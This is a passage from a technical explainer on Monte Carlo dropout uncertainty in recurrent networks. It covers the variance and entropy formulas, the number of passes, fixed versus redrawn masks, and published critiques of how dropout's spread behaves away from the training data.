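1. Draw a mask for every place where training applied dropout, at the same dropout rates.
2. Run the network over the sequence, and over any further steps it has to forecast, without changing the masks.
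3. Record the output.
4. Draw new masks and repeat until there are $R$ outputs, $\hat y_1, \dots, \hat y_R$.

Many papers write $T$ for the number of passes, but here $T$ already stands for the number of time steps.

The passes don't depend on each other, so a program can run $R$ copies of the sequence in one batch. Each copy needs its own masks. If the code shares one random draw across the batch, as Fortunato and colleagues' training algorithm does, every copy returns the same output and the model appears to have no uncertainty.

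### Forecasts of a quantity

For a continuous quantity such as a water level, the forecast is the average of the outputs, and its variance has two parts:

$$\bar y = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\hat y_r, \qquad \text{Var}[y^*] \approx \frac{1}{\tau} + \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}(\hat y_r - \bar y)^2$$

The sum on the right is the variance of the passes and represents epistemic uncertainty. The term $1/\tau$ is the variance of the noise around the forecast and represents aleatoric uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani introduced this use of dropout for networks without recurrence. Ulmer explains in *Recoding latent sentence representations* (2019) that it carries over to recurrent networks if the masks stay fixed throughout the sequence.

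Suppose the passes have a standard deviation of 3 cm and the noise has a standard deviation of 4 cm. The variances add up to 25 cm², so the total standard deviation is 5 cm and an approximate 95 percent interval is the mean plus or minus 10 cm. Without the noise term, the interval would be plus or minus 6 cm. With few passes, dividing the sum of squared deviations by $R-1$ is better than dividing by $R$, which makes the variance of the passes 10 percent too small on average at $R = 10$.

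Someone has to supply $\tau$. It already appears in the training objective, where the derivation gave a weight penalty of $\frac{1-p}{2\tau N}\lVert M\rVert^2$. Gal and Ghahramani solve this expression for $\tau$. They first replace the standard normal prior with a normal prior of variance $1/\ell^2$, which multiplies the penalty by $\ell^2$. If the user trained with a weight penalty of $\lambda\lVert M\rVert^2$, the two penalties have to be equal, and so

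$$\tau = \frac{(1-p)\,\ell^2}{2N\lambda}$$

Here $p$ is the dropout rate, $N$ is the number of training sequences and $\lambda$ is the weight decay strength. The length-scale $\ell$ represents how smooth we believe the function is. A long length-scale favours small weights and an output that changes slowly with the input.

This formula is easy to misapply. Gal and Ghahramani's version has $p$ in place of $1-p$ because their $p$ is the probability of keeping a unit. Ulmer copies that version but describes $p$ as the dropout probability. At a dropout rate of 0.1, this mistake makes $\tau$ nine times too small and the standard deviation of the noise three times too large. The factor of 2 applies when the loss is half the squared error, and disappears if the software minimises the plain mean squared error.

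More seriously, the formula does not take into account the size of the forecast errors. People usually choose $\lambda$ to make forecasts accurate, and doubling it doubles $1/\tau$ even though the sensors are no noisier than before. In *Uncertainty Quality*, a chapter of the thesis *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2016), Gal fitted a non-recurrent network to about 200 normalised measurements of solar irradiance, with some stretches removed. A weight decay of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ gave $\tau = 2{,}500\,\ell^2$. With $\ell = 1$, that implies a noise standard deviation of only 0.02. The network's intervals over the missing stretches were considerably too narrow. Gal blames variational inference, which tends to underestimate uncertainty, but also notes the extremely high $\tau$.

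A safer approach is to choose $\tau$, or equivalently $\ell$, on held-out data by maximising the likelihood of the true values. For one case, the log-likelihood is approximately

$$\log p(y^* \mid x^*, D) \approx \log\left(\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\mathcal{N}(y^*;\, \hat y_r,\, 1/\tau)\right)$$

The likelihood is calculated by placing a bell curve on the output of each pass and averaging the curves. If the precision $\tau$ is too small, the curves are wide and low, which lowers the likelihood even when the forecast is good. If $\tau$ is too large, the curves are so narrow that the likelihood drops sharply whenever the forecast misses.

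### A second output for the noise

A single $\tau$ gives every forecast the same amount of noise, although river levels scatter more in a flood than in a dry week. A common alternative is to give the network two outputs at each step, a mean $\mu$ and a variance $v$, and to train both on the negative log-likelihood of a normal distribution:

$$\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2v} + \frac{1}{2}\log v$$

The network learns to predict the variance $v$ without being given the noise level of each training case. For a given squared error, this loss is lowest when $v$ equals that squared error, so across similar inputs $v$ moves towards their average squared error. The logarithm stops the network from predicting a huge variance everywhere.

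Atila and Spence (2026), in *Deep Learning-Based Metamodeling of Nonlinear Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, combine this output with MC dropout in an LSTM that predicts how buildings move in earthquakes. Pass $r$ then returns both $\mu_r$ and $v_r$, and the total variance is

$$\text{Var}[y^*] \approx \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} v_r + \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}(\mu_r - \bar\mu)^2$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means. The average of the $v_r$ takes the place of $1/\tau$ and can differ from one time step to the next.

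The loss has two weaknesses. First, the gradient that corrects the mean is proportional to $(y-\mu)/v$, so the cases with the largest predicted variance have the least influence on the mean, and training can neglect the cases that are hardest to fit. Atila and Spence add a weighting factor to the loss to improve the optimisation. Second, the network learns $v$ from its errors on the training data. If it overfits, those errors are too small, and so are the predicted variances.

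### Class probabilities

A classifier returns a probability for each class, so the variance of a single number no longer summarises its passes. Let $\pi_{r,c}$ be the probability of class $c$ in pass $r$, and let $\bar\pi_c$ be its average over the passes. The predictive entropy is the entropy of the average:

$$H_{\text{pred}} = -\sum_c \bar\pi_c \log \bar\pi_c$$

It is zero when the average puts all its probability on one class and reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of classes, when all classes are equally likely. The expected entropy instead takes the entropy of each pass first and then averages:

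$$H_{\text{exp}} = -\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_c \pi_{r,c} \log \pi_{r,c}$$

The difference $H_{\text{pred}} - H_{\text{exp}}$ is the mutual information between the class and the weights, which is how much one would expect to learn about the class by finding out which weight setting is right. It is zero when all passes give the same class probabilities. People commonly read the expected entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty.

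One example is a network that classifies a pump as faulty or not faulty. The entropies below use natural logarithms, so they are in nats.

| Probability of a fault | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in every pass | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.95 in half the passes, 0.05 in the other half | 0.693 | 0.199 | 0.495 |
| 0.99 in every pass | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

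When every pass gives 0.5, the readings leave the pump's condition uncertain under all the sampled weight settings. This is reasonable if half of the training sequences with similar readings came from faulty pumps. When the passes split evenly between 0.95 and 0.05, each prediction is nearly certain but the predictions conflict, and more training data might resolve the conflict. Predictive entropy is the same in both cases, and only mutual information distinguishes them.

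When every pass gives 0.99, all three measures indicate near certainty. The pump may have an obvious fault of a familiar kind, or a broken sensor may be sending values unlike anything in the training data and the network happens to output 0.99 under every mask. The measures can't distinguish these two situations because they depend only on the outputs of the passes.

*Uncertainty Quality* describes how repeated passes disagreed in an image classifier with dropout only before its last layer. Gal rotated a handwritten 1 in twelve stages and ran the network 100 times on each image. The network classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the remaining five as 7. Around the two images classified as 5, the probability given to a class varied between passes over almost the whole range from 0 to 1. A single pass could give a value close to 1, so anyone who ran the network only once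 could have mistaken the answer for a confident one.

Ulmer uses predictive entropy for an LSTM that predicts the next word, averaging the word probabilities over the passes at each position. In language, high entropy often means only that many words could come next, even if all the passes give similar probabilities. Mutual information would leave out that kind of uncertainty.

### How many passes to run

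With a finite number of passes, the measured spread is itself an estimate. If the outputs follow a roughly normal distribution, the estimated standard deviation has a relative error of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(R-1)}}$$

The error is 24 percent for 10 passes, 10 percent for 50 and 7 percent for 100. Halving it takes about four times as many passes.

Gal used 1,000 passes to draw plots but found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate of the mean and the uncertainty. Ten may well be enough for a rough interval around one forecast, but ranking forecasts by uncertainty takes more. If the true spread of one forecast is 20 percent larger than that of another, estimates from 10 passes will put the two in the wrong order about 30 percent of the time. With 50 passes, this falls to about 10 percent.

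The normal approximation can be too optimistic for dropout. Suppose that nearly all of the spread comes from one hidden unit with a dropout rate of 0.1. The chance that this unit never drops out in 10 passes is $0.9^{10}$, or 35 percent, and in that case the measured spread is close to zero. With 50 passes, the chance is about half a percent. Percentile intervals also need more passes than a standard deviation, because even with 100 passes, each end of a 95 percent interval depends on the two or three most extreme outputs at that end.

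The mutual information estimate also has a systematic error. With one pass it is always zero. If each pass in the pump example gives 0.95 or 0.05 with equal chance, two passes agree half the time, and the estimate is then zero. The average estimate from two passes is therefore about 0.247, half the correct value of 0.495. With 10 passes the average is about 0.45. Comparisons between models should therefore use the same number of passes.

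Ulmer measured speed on the Penn Treebank with 1, 5, 10, 25 and 50 passes. It fell from 67 words per second with one pass to 48 with five and 7 with fifty. Each pass added roughly 2.5 milliseconds per word to a fixed time of about 12 milliseconds. The uncertainty estimates from different numbers of passes were highly correlated. Perplexity was lowest with five passes, at 138.0, but varied so much between training runs that the differences may be due to chance. These figures are only a rough guide to recurrent variational dropout. Ulmer's model also used the uncertainty to correct its hidden state at every word, which slowed it further, and the reported results leave out recurrent variational dropout because it did far worse in preliminary experiments.

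Extra passes reduce only the sampling error, not any mismatch between $q$ and the true posterior.

### Holding or redrawing the masks in a forecast

In a forecast over several steps, how the masks are handled also changes the width of the error bars. Suppose a network predicts the water level in a tank by adding an hourly change to the previous level. Each mask shifts the predicted change by a random offset with mean zero and standard deviation $s$.

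If the mask stays the same for 25 hours, the offset is the same every hour and the final level is wrong by 25 times that offset. If the hourly offset has standard deviation $s$ over many passes, the final level has standard deviation $25s$. If the network draws a new mask every hour, the offsets are independent and partly cancel. Their variances add up to $25s^2$, so the standard deviation is only $5s$. Over $n$ steps the standard deviations are $ns$ and $\sqrt{n}\,s$, and the gap between them grows with the length of the forecast.

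The difference is smaller if the network forgets. If 90 percent of an old error survives each step, the standard deviation after 25 steps is about $9.3s$ with one fixed mask and $2.3s$ with a new mask every hour. If only half survives, the values are $2s$ and about $1.2s$. The choice between a fixed mask and new ones therefore matters most for networks with long memory, which is the main reason to use an LSTM.

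Holding the mask fixed is consistent with the derivation, in which a single unknown setting of the weights applies at every step. If the weights make the forecast tank fill too quickly in one hour, they will tend to do so in the next. Some programs forecast one hour at a time and feed each prediction back into the network as an input. Unless such a program stores the masks between calls, it will draw new ones every hour and its long-range intervals will be too narrow.

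Gal discusses a related choice in *Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, for separate test points in a network without recurrence. Drawing new masks for every point produces a jagged curve, because each point comes from a different function. Using one set of masks for all the points produces a smooth curve, which is a draw from the distribution over functions. Both methods can estimate the mean and variance at each point, but Gal recommends new masks for this because they make the estimates less noisy. The choice matters for any quantity that combines several points. For example, if an operator adds seven daily inflow forecasts, each with standard deviation $s$, the total will have a standard deviation of about $2.6s$ if each forecast uses new masks, but it could be as high as $7s$ if they all use the same masks.

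Gal also warns that when a network has only one input, dropping that input removes all the information the network has. In an example with a dropout rate of 0.5 on the first layer, half of the sampled functions were zero everywhere, so Gal set that rate to zero. The same problem arises for a recurrent network that reads a single sensor. At an input dropout rate of 0.2 with fixed masks, the network would forecast without any data in one pass in five.

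### Two structural-response models from 2026

These choices differ between two recent LSTMs that predict the movement of buildings, one by Sapkota and colleagues and the other by Atila and Spence. Both train on computer simulations, use MC dropout and divide uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts, but their uncertainty figures measure different things.

| | Sapkota and colleagues | Atila and Spence |
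|---|---|---|
| Where dropout applies | The fully connected layer after the LSTM | The inputs of the intermediate LSTM layers |
| Dropout rate | Fixed at 0.2 | Learned during training |
| Number of passes | 100 | 50 |
| Noise term | None | A predicted variance |
| Meaning of "aleatoric" | Varying loads and structural properties | Mismatch between the model and the simulation |

Sapkota and colleagues explain that an LSTM needs the same weights at all time steps, but none of their three case studies applies dropout inside the LSTM. The hidden state is therefore identical in all 100 passes, and the passes differ only in how they turn that state into a displacement. If the LSTM incorrectly carries forward the effect of earlier shaking, all 100 curves will contain the same mistake. Errors from the masks also can't build up as they do in the tank example, because the output layer doesn't feed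 back into the LSTM.

Atila and Spence draw their masks once per pass and keep them fixed across all time steps. The masks change the inputs to the upper layers, so their effects can accumulate in those layers' hidden states. Neither model applies dropout to the recurrent connections, so the recurrent weights don't vary and neither model uses the full recurrent variational dropout scheme.

The noise terms differ because the two groups treat noise-free simulations differently. Sapkota and colleagues let the noise variance go to zero, which removes the weight penalty from their training objective and leaves only the spread of the passes in their 95 percent band. Their aleatoric uncertainty enters only through the varying loads and structural properties in the inputs. Atila and Spence also vary these inputs, but they use "aleatoric" for the predicted variance $v$. Since their data contain no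 noise, they attribute this variance mainly to the model's inability to match the simulation exactly.

Sapkota and colleagues count incomplete training as epistemic uncertainty, while Atila and Spence list poor convergence among the causes of aleatoric uncertainty. The "epistemic" bands in the two papers represent different quantities and are not directly comparable.

Sapkota and colleagues modelled a 37-storey steel frame under wind load. Because each pass produces a complete response over time, they could calculate the strain in a ground-floor column separately from each of the 100 displacement histories. The uncertainty was much larger for the strain than for the displacements, because small differences in displacement can cause large differences in strain. They could not have calculated the strain uncertainty from the mean and variance of the displacements at each step, since the strain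 depends on how the displacements of different parts of the frame vary together.

Atila and Spence reduce their 50 passes to a mean and a variance before converting the results back into displacements. In one of their three models, the LSTM predicts a compressed version of the response, and a decoder network expands it. To carry the uncertainty through the decoder, they draw a single standard normal number, multiply it by the total standard deviation of each output, add the result to the mean and decode. They repeat this 50 times. They use the same procedure in the other two models for consistency, although an exact calculation was possible there.

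Using one random number for all time steps and outputs keeps the curves smooth, but it assumes that all the errors rise and fall together. If two errors with standard deviation 1 add up in the decoded response, their sum has a standard deviation of 2 under this assumption, compared with 1.4 if they are independent. If they enter with opposite signs, the assumption makes them cancel completely, and the band becomes too narrow. Decoding each of the 50 passes separately would have preserved the correlations between the errors caused by the masks, so only the correlations in the predicted noise would have had to be assumed.

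## What sets the width of the dropout spread

Dropout passes give different outputs because each one drops different units. The width of the spread depends on how much dropping those units changes the output, and so on the dropout rate, the weights and the activations that the input produces. None of these measures how far the input lies from the training data. Unfamiliar inputs often produce large activations and a wider spread, but for some the spread stays the same or shrinks.

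### One linear unit with two sensors

The simplest case is a single unit that computes a weighted sum of its inputs, $y = \sum_i w_i x_i$, with dropout on the inputs. Most software divides the surviving inputs by $1-p$, which keeps the average output unchanged. One pass then gives

$$\hat y = \sum_i w_i x_i \frac{m_i}{1-p}$$

Each $m_i$ is 1 with probability $1-p$ and 0 otherwise, so its variance is $p(1-p)$. Dividing by $1-p$ turns this into $p/(1-p)$. The masks are independent, so the variances of the terms add up:

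$$\text{Var}[\hat y] = \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i w_i^2 x_i^2$$

Doubling every input doubles the standard deviation, and an input of all zeros has no spread at all.

Suppose two sensors measure the same water level and their readings always matched in training. The readings are standardised, so 0 is the average level, and the unit has learned to average them with weights of 0.5 each. With $p = 0.1$, the factor $p/(1-p)$ is 1/9.

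When both sensors read 2, the sum is $0.25 \times 4 + 0.25 \times 4 = 2$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{2/9} = 0.47$. When one reads 2 and the other reads −2, which never happened in training, the standard deviation is again 0.47, because squaring removes the sign. If the second sensor fails and sends 0 while the first still reads 2, the standard deviation falls to 0.33, so the unit appears more certain with a failed sensor than with two working ones.

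A dead sensor can also raise the spread. If it sends a raw value of zero and the average level is five standard deviations above that, the standardised reading is −5. The readings (2, −5) give a spread with a standard deviation of 0.90. The spread increases because the reading is large in magnitude, so a real flood with equally large readings would raise it too.

For a linear unit, we can compare these figures with the exact posterior. *Deep Insights*, another chapter of Gal's 2016 thesis, works through the case with noise of variance 1 and a standard normal prior on each weight. The posterior covariance of the weights is then $(X^\top X + I)^{-1}$, where each row of $X$ is one training input. Suppose that in each of 100 training cases, the sensors either both read 1 or both read −1. The table gives the standard deviation of the output due to uncertainty about the weights.

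| Readings | Dropout, $p = 0.1$ | Best independent Gaussians | Exact posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2), both working | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| (2, −2), contradictory | 0.47 | 0.28 | 2.83 |
| (2, 0), one dead | 0.33 | 0.20 | 1.42 |

Under the exact posterior, the standard deviation of the prediction is 14 times as large for contradictory readings as for normal ones. The prediction depends only on the sum of the two weights when the sensors agree, and only on their difference when they contradict each other. The training data determine the sum closely, with a standard deviation of 0.1, but barely constrain the difference, which has a standard deviation of 1.4. The posterior therefore has a strong negative correlation between the weights. Dropout has no such correlation because it draws the masks independently.

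Learning a separate standard deviation for every weight doesn't solve the problem. The middle column uses the independent Gaussian distributions of Bayes by Backprop, fitted as well as the variational objective allows, and they also give the same spread for (2, 2) and (2, −2).

### Why variational inference tends to underestimate

The middle column also illustrates a general weakness of variational inference. The divergence $\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ averages over draws from $q$, so it penalises $q$ much more for putting probability where the posterior has almost none than for missing regions where the posterior has plenty. In the two-sensor example, the posterior is a long, narrow ridge, diagonal in the plane of the two weights. Independent Gaussians can't lie along a diagonal, so they have to be narrow in every direction to stay on the ridge. Each weight gets a standard deviation of 0.10, when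 the correct value is 0.71.

Gal states in *Uncertainty Quality* that every variational method underestimates uncertainty unless the true posterior belongs to the chosen family. This claim is too broad if it is meant to cover every forecast. For the readings (2, 2), the independent Gaussians give 0.28, above the exact value of 0.20. The underestimate appears in directions that the training data did not constrain, where an unfamiliar input is likely to lie.

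### How training changes the spread

The training data do influence the spread, through the weights. For a linear unit, the squared error on a training case, averaged over all masks, is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(y - \hat y)^2\bigr] = \Bigl(y - \sum_i w_i x_i\Bigr)^2 + \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i w_i^2 x_i^2$$

The second term is the variance of the passes. Training with dropout therefore reduces both the error and the spread on the training inputs, and weights on inputs that are usually large shrink the most. In the two-sensor example, any two weights that add up to 1 would fit the data without dropout. The variance term makes the weights equal and shrinks them slightly, from 0.5 to 0.47, which lowers the dropout figures in the table by about 5 percent. The loss does not control the spread on inputs that never occur in training.

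This adjustment complicates the effect of the dropout rate. With fixed weights and activations, raising $p$ from 0.1 to 0.2 would multiply the standard deviation of a linear unit by 1.5. Gal trained tanh networks at these two rates on measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide. The network with the lower rate had a smaller spread early in training, but the difference had almost disappeared once both had converged. This result is evidence against the objection that users set the uncertainty simply by choosing the rate.

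The reply doesn't hold generally. In *Dropout Prediction Uncertainty Estimation Using Neuron Activation Strength*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured the average spread of networks' predictions at dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.3, using 100 passes per input. The linear formula with fixed weights predicts that this increase in the rate will nearly double the standard deviation. It rose from 0.020 to 0.032, a factor of 1.6, for a network that predicts clicks on advertisements, but only from 0.146 to 0.161, a factor of 1.1, for one that predicts film ratings. Training seems to offset part of the effect of the higher rate, by an amount that depends on the task. Gal himself writes in *Deep Insights* that, for a model of fixed size, a smaller rate reduces the uncertainty.

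Yu and colleagues also measured how closely the spread follows the activations. They trained a small second network to predict the spread of the 100 dropout passes from the activations of one ordinary pass without dropout. They gave this network no measure of distance from the training data. When the main network had been trained with dropout, its predictions explained 85 to 95 percent of the variance in the spread for film ratings, depending on the dropout rate, but only 46 to 57 percent for handwritten digits.

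Users often choose the dropout rate for accuracy alone. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) searched over dropout rates and weight decay, found the highest accuracy at rates between 8 and 18 percent, and used 12.5 percent. For a linear unit with fixed weights, the spread at 18 percent is 1.6 times the spread at 8 percent, though training would probably narrow that gap.

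### The ceiling in an LSTM

In a linear unit, the spread grows in proportion to the input. An LSTM can't do this, because each hidden unit is the product of an output gate between 0 and 1 and a tanh between −1 and 1. Every $h_k$ therefore lies between −1 and 1. Suppose that a linear read-out with weights $v_k$ and offset $b$ produces the forecast, with rescaled dropout on the hidden units:

$$\hat y = b + \sum_k v_k h_k \frac{m_k}{1-p}$$

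Whatever the masks and the inputs, the output cannot be further from $b$ than

$$A = \frac{1}{1-p}\sum_k |v_k|$$

A quantity that always lies between $b - A$ and $b + A$ has a standard deviation of at most $A$, which it reaches only if half its values lie at each end. So the standard deviation of the passes can't exceed the sum of the absolute output weights divided by $1-p$, however extreme the input. This bound holds even if dropout also acts on the recurrent connections and changes the hidden state from pass to pass.

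This ceiling is usually high. With 64 hidden units, output weights of size 0.1 and $p = 0.2$, it is 8, or eight times the normal variation of a standardised target. If dropout acts only on the read-out, the ceiling is much lower. The hidden state is then the same in every pass, the linear formula applies, and the standard deviation is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_k v_k^2}$$

which is 0.4 in this example. A reading a thousand times larger than any in the training data could not push the spread above 0.4.

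An extreme reading may not even bring the spread close to its ceiling, because it can saturate the gates. Suppose recurrent dropout moves the input $a$ of a gate $\sigma(a)$ up or down by 2 between passes. If an ordinary reading puts $a$ near 0, the gate varies between 0.12 and 0.88, so its effect on the memory differs considerably between passes. If an extreme reading adds 10 to $a$, the gate varies only between 0.9997 and 0.999994. Dropping hidden units can change $a$ only by a limited amount because their values are bounded, but the reading's contribution has no limit, so a large enough reading keeps the gates almost fully open or closed under every recurrent mask.

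The cell can saturate too. When the input and forget gates are both open and the candidate is close to 1, the cell grows by about 1 at each step. After five steps its tanh is 0.9999, and small differences between passes barely change it. The spread from dropout on the read-out then depends on the output gates. It is close to its maximum if they are open, because the hidden units are close to 1 or −1, and it almost vanishes if they are closed, because the hidden units are close to 0. Two equally strange sequences can therefore produce spreads at opposite ends of the range.

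Input dropout is an exception, because it can remove the extreme reading itself. With a fixed mask and $p = 0.1$, about one pass in ten never receives the faulty sensor's data, and that pass's forecast may differ sharply from the others. The same can happen with a working sensor that the forecast relies on heavily.

### Extrapolation beyond the data

Gal used networks without recurrence to test how the spread changes away from the data, which makes the effect of the activation function easy to see. The first dataset had 5,000 noisy points on a curve, and the networks had four hidden layers of 1,024 units. The uncertainty grew far from the data with ReLU units, which pass positive values unchanged and set negative ones to zero, but not with tanh or sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, like an LSTM's.

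The pattern was the same for four approximations to the posterior: ordinary dropout, Gaussian noise on the units, independent Gaussians and mixtures of Gaussians. Dropout and Gaussian noise gave nearly identical uncertainty. In *Deep Insights*, Gal concludes that the spread depends heavily on the activation function and the prior, and seems to depend less on the choice of approximation $q$. Larger networks also tended to have more uncertainty away from the data, because they can fit the same points in more ways.

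In a harder test, Gal trained networks on about 200 carbon dioxide measurements from the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii and used them to extrapolate the series. None reproduced the seasonal cycle. Far beyond the data, a network with ordinary dropout predicted an unreasonable value with high confidence. With MC dropout, the ReLU network's forecast was also wrong, but its error band widened with distance. The band also widened for a Gaussian process, a method that places a probability distribution directly on functions and whose uncertainty can be computed exactly in such problems. The tanh network's band stayed bounded, and Gal had to draw it at eight standard deviations instead of two to make it visible.

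These results are encouraging for ReLU networks and less so for LSTMs. Even in ReLU networks, the spread grows because activations rise with the size of the input, and an input can be unfamiliar without being large, as with the contradictory sensors.

### Gaps inside the data

A gap in the middle of the data tests this more directly, because the missing inputs are no larger than those in the training data. In Gal's solar irradiance test, the dropout spread of a five-layer ReLU network widened over the missing stretches, as a Gaussian process's band did, but the intervals were still considerably too narrow.

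Foong, Burt and colleagues, in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020), proved that some networks can't widen their spread in a gap at all. They considered a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and no dropout on its inputs. Its dropout variance has the same form as that of a linear unit:

$$\text{Var}[\hat y] = \sum_k \text{Var}[w_k]\,\text{ReLU}(a_k)^2$$

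Here $w_k$ is the random output weight of unit $k$, and $a_k$ is its input before the ReLU, which changes linearly with $x$. The square of a ReLU is convex, and a sum of convex functions is also convex. The variance at any point between two inputs is therefore no greater than the larger of the variances at those two inputs. If the variance is low at two clusters of data, it must also be low everywhere on the line between them.

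This limit follows from $q$ alone, so a different prior, longer training or more weight decay can't remove it. The exact posterior behaves differently. Foong and colleagues compared dropout with a Gaussian process and with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that samples from the posterior without assuming a simple shape. On two clusters of points, both reference methods gave much more uncertainty between the clusters than near them, whereas dropout's uncertainty was no higher between them.

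Foong and colleagues also proved that with two hidden layers, some setting of the weights can bring the dropout mean and variance as close as desired to any continuous target functions. Training didn't produce such settings. In networks with one to ten hidden layers of 50 units, the dropout spread was often about ten times too small between the clusters and somewhat too large at them, and adding layers didn't help. Even when training started from weights that gave the right variance between the clusters, further training on the variational objective removed that variance, so the objective is at least partly responsible for the narrow spread there.

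They then used the uncertainty to choose training data for a model of a ship's propulsion plant with 14 inputs. Each method began with five random points and added the most uncertain remaining point 50 times. Always predicting the average would give an error of 1. With one hidden layer, the dropout network's final error was 0.69, compared with 0.22 for random selection. With three hidden layers, dropout did slightly better than random selection, at 0.38 against 0.43. With exact inference in the matching Gaussian process, choosing points by uncertainty instead of at random reduced the error from 0.15 to 0.04. Choosing points by uncertainty therefore suited this problem, but the dropout estimates were too poor for it to work well.

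The convexity proof doesn't apply to LSTMs, since their activations aren't ReLUs, but an LSTM with dropout also has independent masks, which are the cause behind the result. Foong and colleagues note that correlations between weights could lower the variance at the data while leaving it high in between, and that independent masks leave these correlations out.

Dropping the inputs, as recurrent variational dropout does, brings a different problem. Foong and colleagues give a counterexample for networks of any depth, in which the spread can't be small at two inputs with very different forecasts. A network with one sensor shows why. The fraction $p$ of passes that lose the sensor give the same distribution of outputs for every sequence. If the average forecasts for two sequences differ by $\Delta$, their standard deviations must add up to at least

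$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}\;\Delta$$

At $p = 0.2$ this minimum is half of $\Delta$. If two forecasts are 4 metres apart, at least one has a standard deviation of 1 metre or more, even if the training data contain thousands of examples of both sequences. With three sensors, dropout removes all of them in only 0.8 percent of passes, and the minimum falls to 9 percent of $\Delta$.

In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) again found that dropout gave too little uncertainty in gaps in the training data. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units on 15, 50 or 150 points from a wavy curve, with none from the middle of the range. The uncertainty from a Gaussian process and from a Bayesian neural network sampled by Monte Carlo rose in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, but the dropout spread, at a rate of 0.15,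 stayed nearly constant everywhere. The spread was just as flat in a two-dimensional version with a hole in the data, although the errors inside the hole were large.

The flat spread beyond the ends of the data seems to contradict Gal's result for ReLU networks, but the scale of the tests may explain the difference. Gal used 1,024 units per layer and tested far from the data, while Djupskås and colleagues used 32 units and tested only a short way past the last training point. They say the method needs more experiments before anyone rejects it completely. When they combined dropout networks trained from different random starting points, the uncertainty did rise in the gap. The predictions of the separately trained networks differed there, even though the masks of any one network produced little extra variation.

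### Whether the spread shrinks with more data

Epistemic uncertainty should fall as data accumulate, but Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer proved in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that the spread from dropout with a fixed rate can stay the same. Copying every training case many times doesn't change the average loss for any setting of the weights. The best weights therefore stay the same, as do the probabilities of the masks, so the spread doesn't change. This matters for the programs Osband and colleagues were concerned with, which learn by trial and error and must distinguish actions they have tried once from those they have tried a thousand times.

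In the two-sensor example, duplicating the 100 training cases to make 200 reduces the exact standard deviation for the readings (2, 2) from 0.20 to 0.14, while the dropout standard deviation stays at 0.47. Osband and colleagues admit that exact copies are artificial, but new cases of the same kind have nearly the same effect.

Foong and colleagues correctly point out that the proof keeps the weight decay fixed, whereas the variational derivation requires it to fall as the dataset grows. Reducing the weight decay doesn't fix the method, because it allows larger weights, which increase the spread. In the two-sensor example, this adjustment raises the spread by about a quarter of a percent when the data double.

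A better approach is to learn the dropout rate from the data. In *Deep Insights*, Gal shows that for a linear model the best rate falls to zero as the amount of data grows without limit. He also trained networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 units on between 10 and 10,000 noisy points from a straight line, learning the dropout rates during training. The rates in every layer except the first fell from near 0.5 with 10 points to between 0.1 and 0.2 with 10,000, and epistemic uncertainty fell too. The first layer's rate, which applies to the input itself, was close to zero at every dataset size.

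Learning the dropout rate makes the spread shrink as training data grows, but not necessarily at the right speed. For the two sensors with ten training cases, Gal's linear formula gives a best rate of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.57 for the readings (2, 2), close to the exact value of 0.62. With 100 cases, the best rate is about four in a million and the standard deviation is 0.003, when it should be 0.20. Wide networks are less prone to this collapse, because the term in the objective that favours a rate of 0.5 grows with the number of units. Osband and colleagues accept that a learned rate improves the approximation, but note that nothing guarantees how fast it approaches the correct answer. A study of supernova classification tested the effect of training-set size in recurrent networks.

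### Problems with the variational objective

Learning the rate requires an objective that can be trusted to compare different rates. The limiting version of the dropout divergence that Hron and colleagues derived casts doubt on this. They reached it both from narrow bell curves and from a prior restricted to a fine grid of values, in each case by subtracting a constant that grows without limit. They call it the quasi-KL divergence:

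$$\text{QKL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\log \frac{q(\omega)}{p(\omega)}\right]$$

Here $q(\omega)$ is the probability of one masked setting of the weights, while $p(\omega)$ is a density. The formula looks like the ordinary divergence but lacks some of its properties. For example, its minimum is not necessarily zero.

This makes no difference to a user who trains the weights at a fixed dropout rate, but it matters when someone uses the value of the objective to choose other settings. An ordinary variational objective is a lower bound on the log probability of the training data, so a higher value is some evidence for a better model. The quasi-KL version isn't such a bound. Hron and colleagues warn that using it to tune the prior could favour settings that suit the approximation over those that suit the data. They suggest this may be why people usually have to tune dropout models on held-out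 data.

Gal met a similar problem when he compared networks with different dropout rates on his noisy dataset. He fixed the noise precision $\tau$ at 10, 20 or 50 and checked whether networks with a better variational objective also had a better likelihood on test data. They did when $\tau$ was 20 or 50, but when it was 10, a dropout rate of 0.5 gave a better objective than no dropout and a worse test likelihood. This failure is worrying because 10 was the true precision of the data. When Gal repeated the experiment with far more data, the objective and the test likelihood agreed.

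These tests also suggest that the dropout spread can make up for a wrong noise setting. At $\tau = 50$, the assumed noise had a standard deviation of 0.14, while the true value was 0.32. The network without dropout couldn't cover the scatter of the data, and higher dropout rates covered it better until the network began to underfit. A dropout rate tuned this way partly reflects the noise in the data, even though people usually read the spread of the passes as epistemic uncertainty.

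### Whether MC dropout is Bayesian

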